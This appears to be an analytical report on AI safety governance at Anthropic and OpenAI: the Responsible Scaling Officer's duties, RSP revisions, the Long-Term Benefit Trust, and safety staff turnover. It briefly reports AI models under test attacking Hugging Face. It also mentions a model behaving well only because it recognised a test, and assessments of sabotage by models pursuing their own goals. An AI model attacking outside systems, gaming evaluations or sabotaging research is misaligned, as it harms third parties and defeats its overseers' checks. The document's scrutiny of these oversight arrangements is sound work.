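Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024 and very probably still holds the post in December 2026. Nobody else is known to have held a single-officer safety post for as long. During his time as RSO, Anthropic activated stronger protections for its models, dropped its promise to pause if it could not make them safe enough, and began publishing Risk Reports.

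Under Anthropic's rules, Kaplan and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, together approve the main decisions about models. Kaplan is also the company's chief science officer and a co-founder whose shares were worth about $14 billion in October 2026. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having any financial interest in the company but sets no such rule for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

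### The RSO's duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the RSO six duties. Most of them also appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which changed only a footnote in version 2.1 and so did not change the role.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Proposes them to the board | Proposes them |
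| Models | Approves training and deployment decisions | Approves development and deployment decisions |
| Major contracts | Checks them against the policy | Same |
| Resources | Makes sure the policy has enough | Same |
| Reports of breaches | Receives and deals with them | Same, but staff can choose another recipient |
| Meaning of the policy | Makes judgement calls | Same |
| Serious breaches | Must tell the board promptly | The company must tell the board |
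| Extra tests | Can order a full assessment | No stated power |
| A model just below a danger threshold | Can limit further training | No stated power |

One decision can involve several of these duties. For example, if a cloud company wants to sell Claude with weaker filters against misuse, the RSO reviews the contract and can object to it. If the policy is unclear about whether it allows weaker filters, he also interprets it. Anthropic could lose a large customer if he reads the policy strictly.

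The newer version describes a narrower job. In 2025 the RSO was "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure the policy was well designed and carried out, but in 2026 he is responsible only for carrying it out. An RSO worried about a danger the policy overlooked could have cited the older wording as a reason to act.

Kaplan can still refuse to approve a model until staff test it again, which partly makes up for losing his two powers over testing and training. But a refusal comes late and puts him in open disagreement with Amodei. Before he lost those powers, he could order extra tests early and on his own authority.

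### Approving a Risk Report

A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released and the more dangerous ones it uses only internally. The company usually asks its own staff and trusted outsiders for comments before Amodei and Kaplan make the final decision.

Afterwards they must promptly share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Version 2.2 required them to do this "before moving forward" with a model. The 2026 version omits that condition, so the company could release a model before any director or trustee had read the case for it.

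If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a good rule, since a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. But Kaplan also approves that report, so he would be accepting or rejecting an assessment of his own earlier decision.

The procedure changes when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. For example, tests might show that a model could help a small team make a chemical weapon, and that Anthropic's filters would stop most but not all attempts. If Kaplan and Amodei judge that the filters make the risk acceptable, their approval is enough. If their main argument is that a rival's model already offers the same help, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic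 also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare competitors' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Both bodies' approval is required only when this argument "plays a major role", and the policy does not specify who decides whether it does. If Amodei and Kaplan decide, they could keep the final decision for themselves by basing their case on something else. The directors and trustees would see the report afterwards and could object, but Anthropic might already have acted.

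### What Anthropic decided under Kaplan

Anthropic's policy documents and public change log attribute these decisions to the company and do not name Kaplan. His formal role in them follows from the rules, under which the RSO and the chief executive jointly propose changes to the policy and approve decisions about models.

| Date | Decision | Kaplan's formal part |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Added and divided danger thresholds (version 2.1) | Joint proposer |
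| 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models (version 2.2) | Joint proposer |
| May 2025 | Activated ASL-3 protections | Joint approver |
| By 10 February 2026 | Found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research | Joint approver |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral commitment to pause (version 3.0) | Joint proposer |
| February 2026 | Published the first Risk Report | Joint approver |
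| 9 November 2026 | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approver of the release |

The ASL-3 protections were the most demanding commitment of Kaplan's first year. They combine filters and monitoring against misuse, particularly attempts to get help with weapons, with stronger security against model theft. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of an Anthropic announcement, dates their activation to May 2025. It was probably in the second half of the month, because the version of the policy that took effect on 14 May still placed every model at the lower level.

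The same version made the new standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for getting past the filters was more likely to lead to that than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

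That reasoning is sound for misuse by the public but less sound for a single determined buyer of stolen weights. Anthropic also should have explained the timing more fully in its log, where it called the change "a minor revision". If Anthropic followed its rules, Kaplan and Amodei proposed the lower standard within weeks of having to certify that the company met it, although the board had to approve the change.

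### Automated research and the end of the pause

In February 2026 Kaplan had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed extra safeguards for any model that could, and it would also have to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but it admitted that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

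Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold and the promise to make a full case for safety once a model reached it. Risk Reports may include some of the same material. The remaining threshold is much higher. Under version 3.4, a model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

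The July 2026 revision made doubling harder to establish. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but AI researchers' use of those tools kept it steady, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the opposing trends might continue to cancel out. This is a defensible way to identify runaway progress, but AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering the rule.

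Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information. A finding that the threshold has been crossed could therefore lead to an outside review of Kaplan's work. As chief science officer, he is well placed to tell whether AI has transformed the company's research, but he also helps lead that research.

Version 3.0 also changed what happens when safeguards are late. The old policy required Anthropic to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and the company did not yet have that security in place. Anthropic now argues that pausing while others continue could let less careful developers take the lead. According to GovAI, the company also thought the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards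 or a pause.

The incentive problem was real for the two executives who made those findings, and removing the penalty may make them more honest about danger. But it also took away Kaplan's best argument as RSO for stopping, which was that the rules required a pause. Now he has to persuade Amodei that a pause is wise, or withhold his own approval and rely on a policy with no procedure for a deadlock.

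How much Anthropic gave up is open to dispute. A footnote in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar safeguards. GovAI thought a pause was unlikely even under the old rules, and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. It still concluded that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause. It promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold and cannot show that it has contained the risk. It makes the same promise if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

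Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, according to GovAI. In early 2025 he reported to Kaplan, so Kaplan may have supervised the drafting as well as proposing the new version to the board. The documents do not show what Kaplan changed or whether he had doubts.

### The releases before the share sale

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company began presenting itself to investors the next day, in a roadshow for its first public share sale. The dates do not prove that the sale influenced the release, because a company with frequent releases will often have one close to another important event. But if the Responsible Scaling Officer had wanted another month of testing, the delay would have been very expensive for the company at that point.

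Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary links the activation to criticism of Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. If Anthropic activated the rules for automated research, this would be the most important finding of Kaplan's tenure and could make an external review mandatory.

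The quality of these decisions also depends on the Risk Reports. METR has questioned the reports' methods, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### Whether Kaplan still holds the post

The most recent evidence is indirect. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), signing as "Co-founder and Chief Science Officer". The byline omits the RSO post, but executives often give only their main title. Anthropic had updated its policy page two days earlier, and version 3.4, which requires the company to keep an RSO, was still in force.

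Kaplan has very probably served for about 26 months, twice as long as Sam McCandlish, since Anthropic announced the change when he took over in 2024 and is not known to have named a successor. No source directly confirms that he still held the role in December, because version 3.4 of the policy does not name the RSO or require Anthropic to announce a new one. Anthropic could settle the question by adding the RSO's name and start date to its policy page.

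### Kaplan's interest in the models he approves

Anthropic's filing for the share sale showed the size of the financial conflict. Each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $14 billion, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a delayed model lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, Kaplan would lose about $140 million on paper. Kanchwala estimates in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that each stake would be worth $27 billion to $29 billion if the sale valued the company at $2 trillion.

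The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. This weakens the personal motive, though Kanchwala notes that the pledges are not binding. A donor may also want the shares to rise to have more to give.

Kaplan will also share control of the company. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity run by Kaplan and the other six co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, although the trustees can elect a majority of the board. Kaplan would be harder to overrule than an ordinary employee, which could help an RSO who wanted to refuse to approve a model, but he would also be one of the owners whose plans the RSO is supposed to check.

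Kaplan's scientific post creates a conflict that selling his shares would not remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Kaplan wrote in December that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The two positions are compatible if people stay in control of the process, but Kaplan still has to help the research succeed and also judge when it has become too dangerous.

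Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there. Anthropic also avoids reviewers whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with companies like it, because they might be reluctant to criticise. Kaplan would fail the financial test, and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, would fail the relationship test.

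Anthropic cannot hold its RSO to the whole standard, because any employee's salary is also a financial interest. But $14 billion in shares is a far larger interest than a salary. The company could choose an RSO with a smaller shareholding, or require Kaplan to hand over a decision when the money at stake is unusually large, as it was in November.

### Checks on the RSO

Anthropic has improved its complaints procedure since 2024. At that time, reports of breaches went to the RSO by default, and the company kept the procedure private. It has since published the procedure, and in February 2026 it added new channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under version 3.4, staff can take a complaint to Kaplan or to others, including at least one executive who does not report to him. Complaints about the RSO's conduct still go to at least one director.

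In 2025 the RSO regularly updated the board, but only on substantial cases and overall trends. The board now gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, whether or not an investigation supported them, which makes it harder for an RSO to dismiss a complaint without the board hearing about it. The policy also promises protection from retaliation and bars contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

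However, the policy does not require the director who hears complaints about the RSO to be independent of the founders. In 2024, according to an Anthropic employee, that director was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who now chairs the board. An employee with a complaint about Kaplan might reasonably prefer to take it to someone who is not one of his co-founders.

The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. If Kaplan followed every step but accepted a weak argument for a model's safety, he would probably break no rule. Version 3.0 made this more likely by replacing many fixed requirements with judgement.

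The yearly review by an outside party has the same limit because it still covers only procedure. Anthropic's log of policy updates up to May 2026 does not include results from any such review. The trustees must approve the choice of reviewers for Risk Reports, but the policy gives them no such role for the yearly review.

An external review of a Risk Report is a better check, because the reviewer examines the reasoning and can publish disagreements. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to ask for one at any time. If Kaplan, Amodei, the board or the trustees declare a public report too heavily redacted, a review becomes compulsory, but only for a model past the automated-research threshold. Most reports are therefore reviewed only if the trustees ask for it or the company is willing.

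### The argument over a founder as RSO

Anthropic does not explain in version 3.4 why the RSO should be a founder or a senior scientist. But the usual case for a senior insider applies strongly to these duties, because the RSO may have to object to profitable contracts and tell research teams to wait. Having an RSO of Kaplan's rank probably helped when Anthropic had to build the ASL-3 protections.

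His scientific knowledge is useful too. In his December article, Kaplan published data on how Anthropic's models had improved during pretraining and discussed whether developers could use such a measure to limit the pace of progress. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A non-specialist RSO might accept a limit based on this measure, which a company could meet while its models still became much more capable.

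The harshest criticism of Anthropic came from a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety, whose *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) carries the group's statement that the company warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The criticism is aimed at the company's strategy and would apply equally if someone else were RSO, though it fits Kaplan's two jobs well. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

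GovAI argues that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Kaplan's seniority gives him the power to act on a bad result but does not make him more likely to find one. GovAI suggests requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level. Kaplan could still use his rank and knowledge to prepare the case, but the directors, most of whom the trustees can elect, would decide whether to accept it.

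## The trustees above Anthropic's officer, 2023 to 2026

Nine people are known to have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) since the company named the first five in September 2023. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was the first chair. In October 2026 he was still chair and was the only founding trustee left. The Trust then had four members and one empty seat.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. They have no vote on most models. They hold no shares, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. For three years Anthropic did not publish how large that majority must be.

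| Trustee | Main job when appointed | Time on the Trust | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | From September 2023 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | September to December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | September 2023 to April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
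| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | From September 2023; gone by July 2026 | Not established |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | From September 2023; gone by July 2026 | Not established |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | From June 2025 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
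| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | From July 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of astrophysics, Harvard | From October 2026 | Serving in October 2026 |

### Departures and slow replacements

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two left within eight months. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes an Anthropic statement that Matheny resigned "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with the policy work of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

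The next known appointment to the Trust was Fontaine's in June 2025, which Anthropic linked to the growing importance of AI for national security. The Trust therefore seems to have had only three members for about fourteen months. In that time Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, changed its Responsible Scaling Officer and activated its ASL-3 protections.

Christiano's departure mattered most for the Trust's technical judgement because he was the only founding trustee whose main job was AI safety research. The first RSP required the officer to report to the Trust every quarter, so Christiano probably saw two reports before he left. He later joined the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

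None of the trustees appointed since then is an AI safety researcher. Stubbs comes closest. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce AI-assisted research. This background prepares him well to question weak evidence, but less well to notice when a model has behaved well only because it recognised a test. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the share sale, still puts AI safety first among the areas of expertise the trustees are meant to have.

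### How the Trust works

The Trust owns Anthropic's Class T stock, which lets it vote for directors but carries no economic rights. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so the trustees must serve a stated purpose rather than a particular group of people. That purpose, which the company shares, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Shah's colleagues must have reappointed him about three times. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), a law professor and two lawyers who helped design the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before making an appointment. They present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. But if reappointments count as appointments,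 the chief executive can also comment every year on the people who oversee him.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit. It must notify the Trust before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

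If the trustees neglect their duty, Anthropic can sue to enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public. The people best placed to sue therefore have money in the company, and would have more reason to complain about an overcautious trustee than a lenient one.

### The directors the trustees elected

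At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

| Director | Other posts | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | About two years, until May 2026 |
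| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, and its chairman when appointed | Since 2025 or earlier |
| Chris Liddell | Formerly an official in Donald Trump's White House | Since April 2026 or earlier |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the Trust.

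Narasimhan's arrival on 14 April 2026 gave the directors elected by the Trust their promised majority more than a year early. The majority ended in May, when Kreps resigned, which loops presumes was over a conflict of interest. The Trust had not filled his seat by 7 October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

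So for at least four months, Amodei could have broken a tie in his own favour on an ordinary question, such as whether to change the RSP. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would normally have failed anyway. The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing a fourth director. They may have wanted to choose carefully before the share sale, but the delay left them without their main power.

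Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to regulators who expect evidence before a launch. Neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's scientists as much as the trustees do.

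The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### What the trustees do in safety decisions

Some Risk Reports need the trustees' approval, but Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the newsletter Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, which overstates the trustees' formal power except in the narrow case of those Risk Reports.

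The trustees' ordinary role is to be informed and consulted. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic regularly briefs them on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and gives them its roadmap of safety goals. The board must consult them before it changes the policy but does not need their agreement. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the trustees could have objected but could not have blocked the change by their own vote.

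The trustees gain more influence from their power to require an external review of a Risk Report. For example, if they doubt a report's evidence that a new model is unlikely to sabotage Anthropic's research, they can require a review of the whole report or only that section. Anthropic must consult the board about the choice of reviewer and get the trustees' approval, so management cannot pick a friendly reviewer on its own. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days.

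This power is useful to people without technical training because it lets them rely on someone else's. But the review can arrive after Anthropic has acted on the report. The company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the directors and trustees see a report, though it has not committed to this. The policy also allows a requested review to be "public or private" and does not specify who chooses. A private review would inform the trustees without putting public pressure on the company.

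If the reviewer found the evidence inadequate and Amodei and the RSO still wanted to go ahead, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected. Replacing directors is a serious threat, but it is slow and disruptive, so it is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who repeatedly ignores danger than to settling a dispute over one launch. Anthropic designed the Trust this way, and wrote in its 2023 account of it that it expected trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range issues and to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy.

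The trustees are not known to have removed a director or demanded an external review. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has made at least two formal requests for delay, which its chair described in court.

### Independence from money and from management

The claim that trustees have no financial stake is well supported. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity, and Quartz (2026) reported that their pay covers only their time and service. A trustee gains nothing from a higher share price, while Jared Kaplan, the RSO, could gain hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic does not make the same claim about the directors the trustees elect.

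Cuéllar's case shows that the company can offer a trustee a job as well as shares. He is a former justice of California's Supreme Court and joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and Anthropic announced that the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way.

Nothing suggests that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee, and he had relevant experience from co-leading California's working group on frontier AI. But a trustee who might want a senior post at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and the remaining trustees now know that such a move is possible. Matheny had resigned over only potential conflicts. A ban on trustees joining the company for a year or two after leaving the Trust would remove most of the problem, but Anthropic is not known to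 have one.

The trustees also have limited time. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, and Stubbs is a working scientist. These jobs make them hard to intimidate, because they don't need the trustee's post. But they can't spend weeks checking a technical report, so they depend on briefings from the executives they are supposed to oversee. The trustees could use their right to request resources to hire independent staff, but it is unclear whether they have ever done so.

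### When stockholders can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees, and the size of the supermajority required rises over time.

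Anthropic calls the last route a "failsafe" and defends it as part of an experiment. It argues that few people get a new structure right at the first attempt, so somebody must be able to correct a mistake. The threshold rises because the company will have learned more by then and the stakes will be higher. The argument for an override has some force because trustees choose their own successors, and without one a poor group could keep itself in control indefinitely.

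Outsiders cannot judge the failsafe without knowing what share of stockholders it requires. An override that takes 95 percent would be an emergency measure, while one that takes 60 percent would leave the trustees in charge only as long as investors were content. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had "not publicly demonstrated" that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The title goes further than the evidence, since the unknown threshold could be very high. But Anthropic was asking the public to rely on the Trust, so the company should have shown that the threshold was high.

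In early October 2026, loops found no override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might also restrict whom the trustees can elect. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements and thought the company might do so during the share sale. On 22 October 2026, four days before the company filed its S-1, the Journal's story still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

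Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have the opposite worry. They warn that it is risky to give guardians of a company's mission the power to override investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on their paper, counted only three companies that had ever tried this, of which one "ended in spectacular failure" and another, OpenAI, had "already melted down once". Investors who share this worry have good reason to want a failsafe and to ask how it works before they buy shares.

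After the share sale, the co-founders' joint company will control just over half the general votes, and the strategic partners who hold most of the non-voting shares will normally cast none. If an override counts votes in the same way, outside investors could not weaken the Trust against the co-founders' wishes. The co-founders, who include the chief executive and the RSO, could weaken it themselves if they gained enough other votes to reach the threshold.

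## OpenAI's safety posts in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness, a post that had been vacant. Less than six months later it moved him to work on self-improving AI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety. When OpenAI found in August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold, it had no Head of Preparedness and only an interim head of safety systems.

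At the start of October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and criticised the company in an essay. News also emerged that week that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext.

| Person | Post | Time in post | Other job | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
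| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | February to end of July 2026 | None known | Reassignment to work on self-improving AI |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2024 to July 2026 | None known | Left the company |
| Mia Glaese | Vice president of research and safety | From July 2026 | Head of alignment | No change known |
| Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems | From July 2026 | None known | No change known |
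| David Robinson | Head of safety transparency | Until October 2026 | None known | Resignation |

### Scandinaro's appointment

Scandinaro announced his move on X on 3 February and wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called him the best candidate he had met and wrote that he would "sleep better tonight", according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026).

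StartupTalky's summary of his LinkedIn profile shows more product work than safety work. From September 2022 to May 2025 he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data (computer-generated training material) for Gemini. He then spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. He had also worked at Everyday Robots, the data-analysis company Palantir and the game-development software company Unity.

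MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes Scandinaro's work at Anthropic as AI safety. "Veteran" overstates his nine months there, although he may have worked on safety elsewhere. Aleksander Madry, the first Head of Preparedness, was known for his research on how models fail. Scandinaro instead brought a product manager's experience of getting several teams to finish something on time, which was useful because the job involved turning test results into working safeguards before a launch date.

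The same article described him as responsible for "ensuring the safe development and deployment" of OpenAI's systems. That overstates the job OpenAI had advertised, which included no stated power to stop a release. He was new to OpenAI, so he had no old loyalties there and few allies apart from the chief executive, who had publicly backed him.

Models under test attacked Hugging Face while he held the post. His part in OpenAI's response to the early warnings is unclear, and no public account credits him with delaying a model or blames him for not delaying one.

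### His move to self-improving AI

At the end of July, Scandinaro gave up the post and began working on the implications of recursive self-improvement. TNW called the new work "a narrower brief, and on most accounts a harder one".

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also said it had built an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Somebody should be working full time on the risks of that plan.

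It is harder to tell whether Scandinaro still has a part in safety decisions. In August OpenAI said that one of its preparedness leaders, whom it did not name, covered self-improvement. If that is Scandinaro, he kept about a third of his old job, with a manager added above him. If somebody else leads that work, his move looks more like Madry's in 2024, when OpenAI moved its chief assessor of catastrophic risks to a research project. Scandinaro is somewhat more likely to be the unnamed leader, because the word "implications" suggests that he studies the dangers of self-improvement, whereas Madry was helping to make models better at reasoning.

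In either case, he is the third consecutive Head of Preparedness whom OpenAI reassigned or allowed to move to other work. None of the three held the post for ten months. Long test programmes and outside audits can easily take that long, so each head probably left work for someone else to finish.

### What changed in March

OpenAI also reportedly changed the safety team's reporting line in a March reorganisation, but the evidence is weak. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) confirms that by early April Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had the title of head of AGI deployment. Her title does not establish who supervised Heidecke.

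In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote the memo that reorganised the safety teams and thanked Heidecke for his work. This is a better clue, because an executive would be more likely to write such a memo if the teams were already in his part of the company. Safety may therefore have moved under Chen in the spring, in which case the July memo only added Glaese as a manager between him and the teams. But Chen might equally have written it because he was about to take over the teams.

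The date the safety teams began answering to the research chief matters because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity in late June and let the tests continue. The merged structure was in place for that mistake only if the teams had moved by then, rather than in July.

### Heidecke's exit and Glaese's promotion

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. He held that post for about two years, much longer than any Head of Preparedness held theirs. He told staff in the second week of July that he was leaving. WIRED, which had seen Chen's memo, reported that his departure followed the reorganisation. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, gives his leaving date as the end of July.

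Heidecke is not known to have given a reason for leaving. He left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). There is no evidence that the attack caused his exit. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had put a new manager above his teams, which executives often take as a reason to leave.

Heidecke was one of several people to leave. Gizmodo noted that Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had resigned four days before the news about Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), left the same month. Of the three, Heidecke and Agarwal had held posts with a formal role in safety decisions. A source told Axios that the summer's executive departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Those departures also included the heads of sales and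 operations, so the comment is weak evidence about why the safety staff left.

Chen expanded Glaese's title from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls this a newly created role, but Lilian Weng had held the same title for only a few months when she left OpenAI in November 2024.

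Her two jobs are closer than her title suggests. Alignment is a kind of safety research, and nobody has reported that she runs the training of new models. Her main conflict, which Weng also had, is that she manages both the staff who make OpenAI's models behave well and the staff who measure whether they do. Chen, one level up, has a much clearer conflict between safety and research progress. As chief research officer, he has to produce better models, and the people who might advise against releasing them are now in his organisation.

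### Who "our head of safety" is

Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement. In August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without using the word "interim" or mentioning Glaese.

Who leads the safety organisation matters because that person oversees the Preparedness Framework together with the SAG. Until July the leader was very probably Heidecke. Since then it could be Jain, who runs the safety teams day to day, or Glaese, who outranks Jain and has "safety" in her title. The spokesperson's phrase suggests Jain. If a safeguard failed, each could reasonably claim that the other had been responsible for it.

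An interim head is also poorly placed to delay a launch. If Jain wanted the permanent job, a delay would hold up the plans of the executives deciding who got it. Replacing a permanent head takes a decision that people notice, but an interim head can simply not be given the job. The latest firm evidence about these posts dates from early October, so it is unclear whether Jain was still interim head in December.

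### The dispute over the Preparedness team

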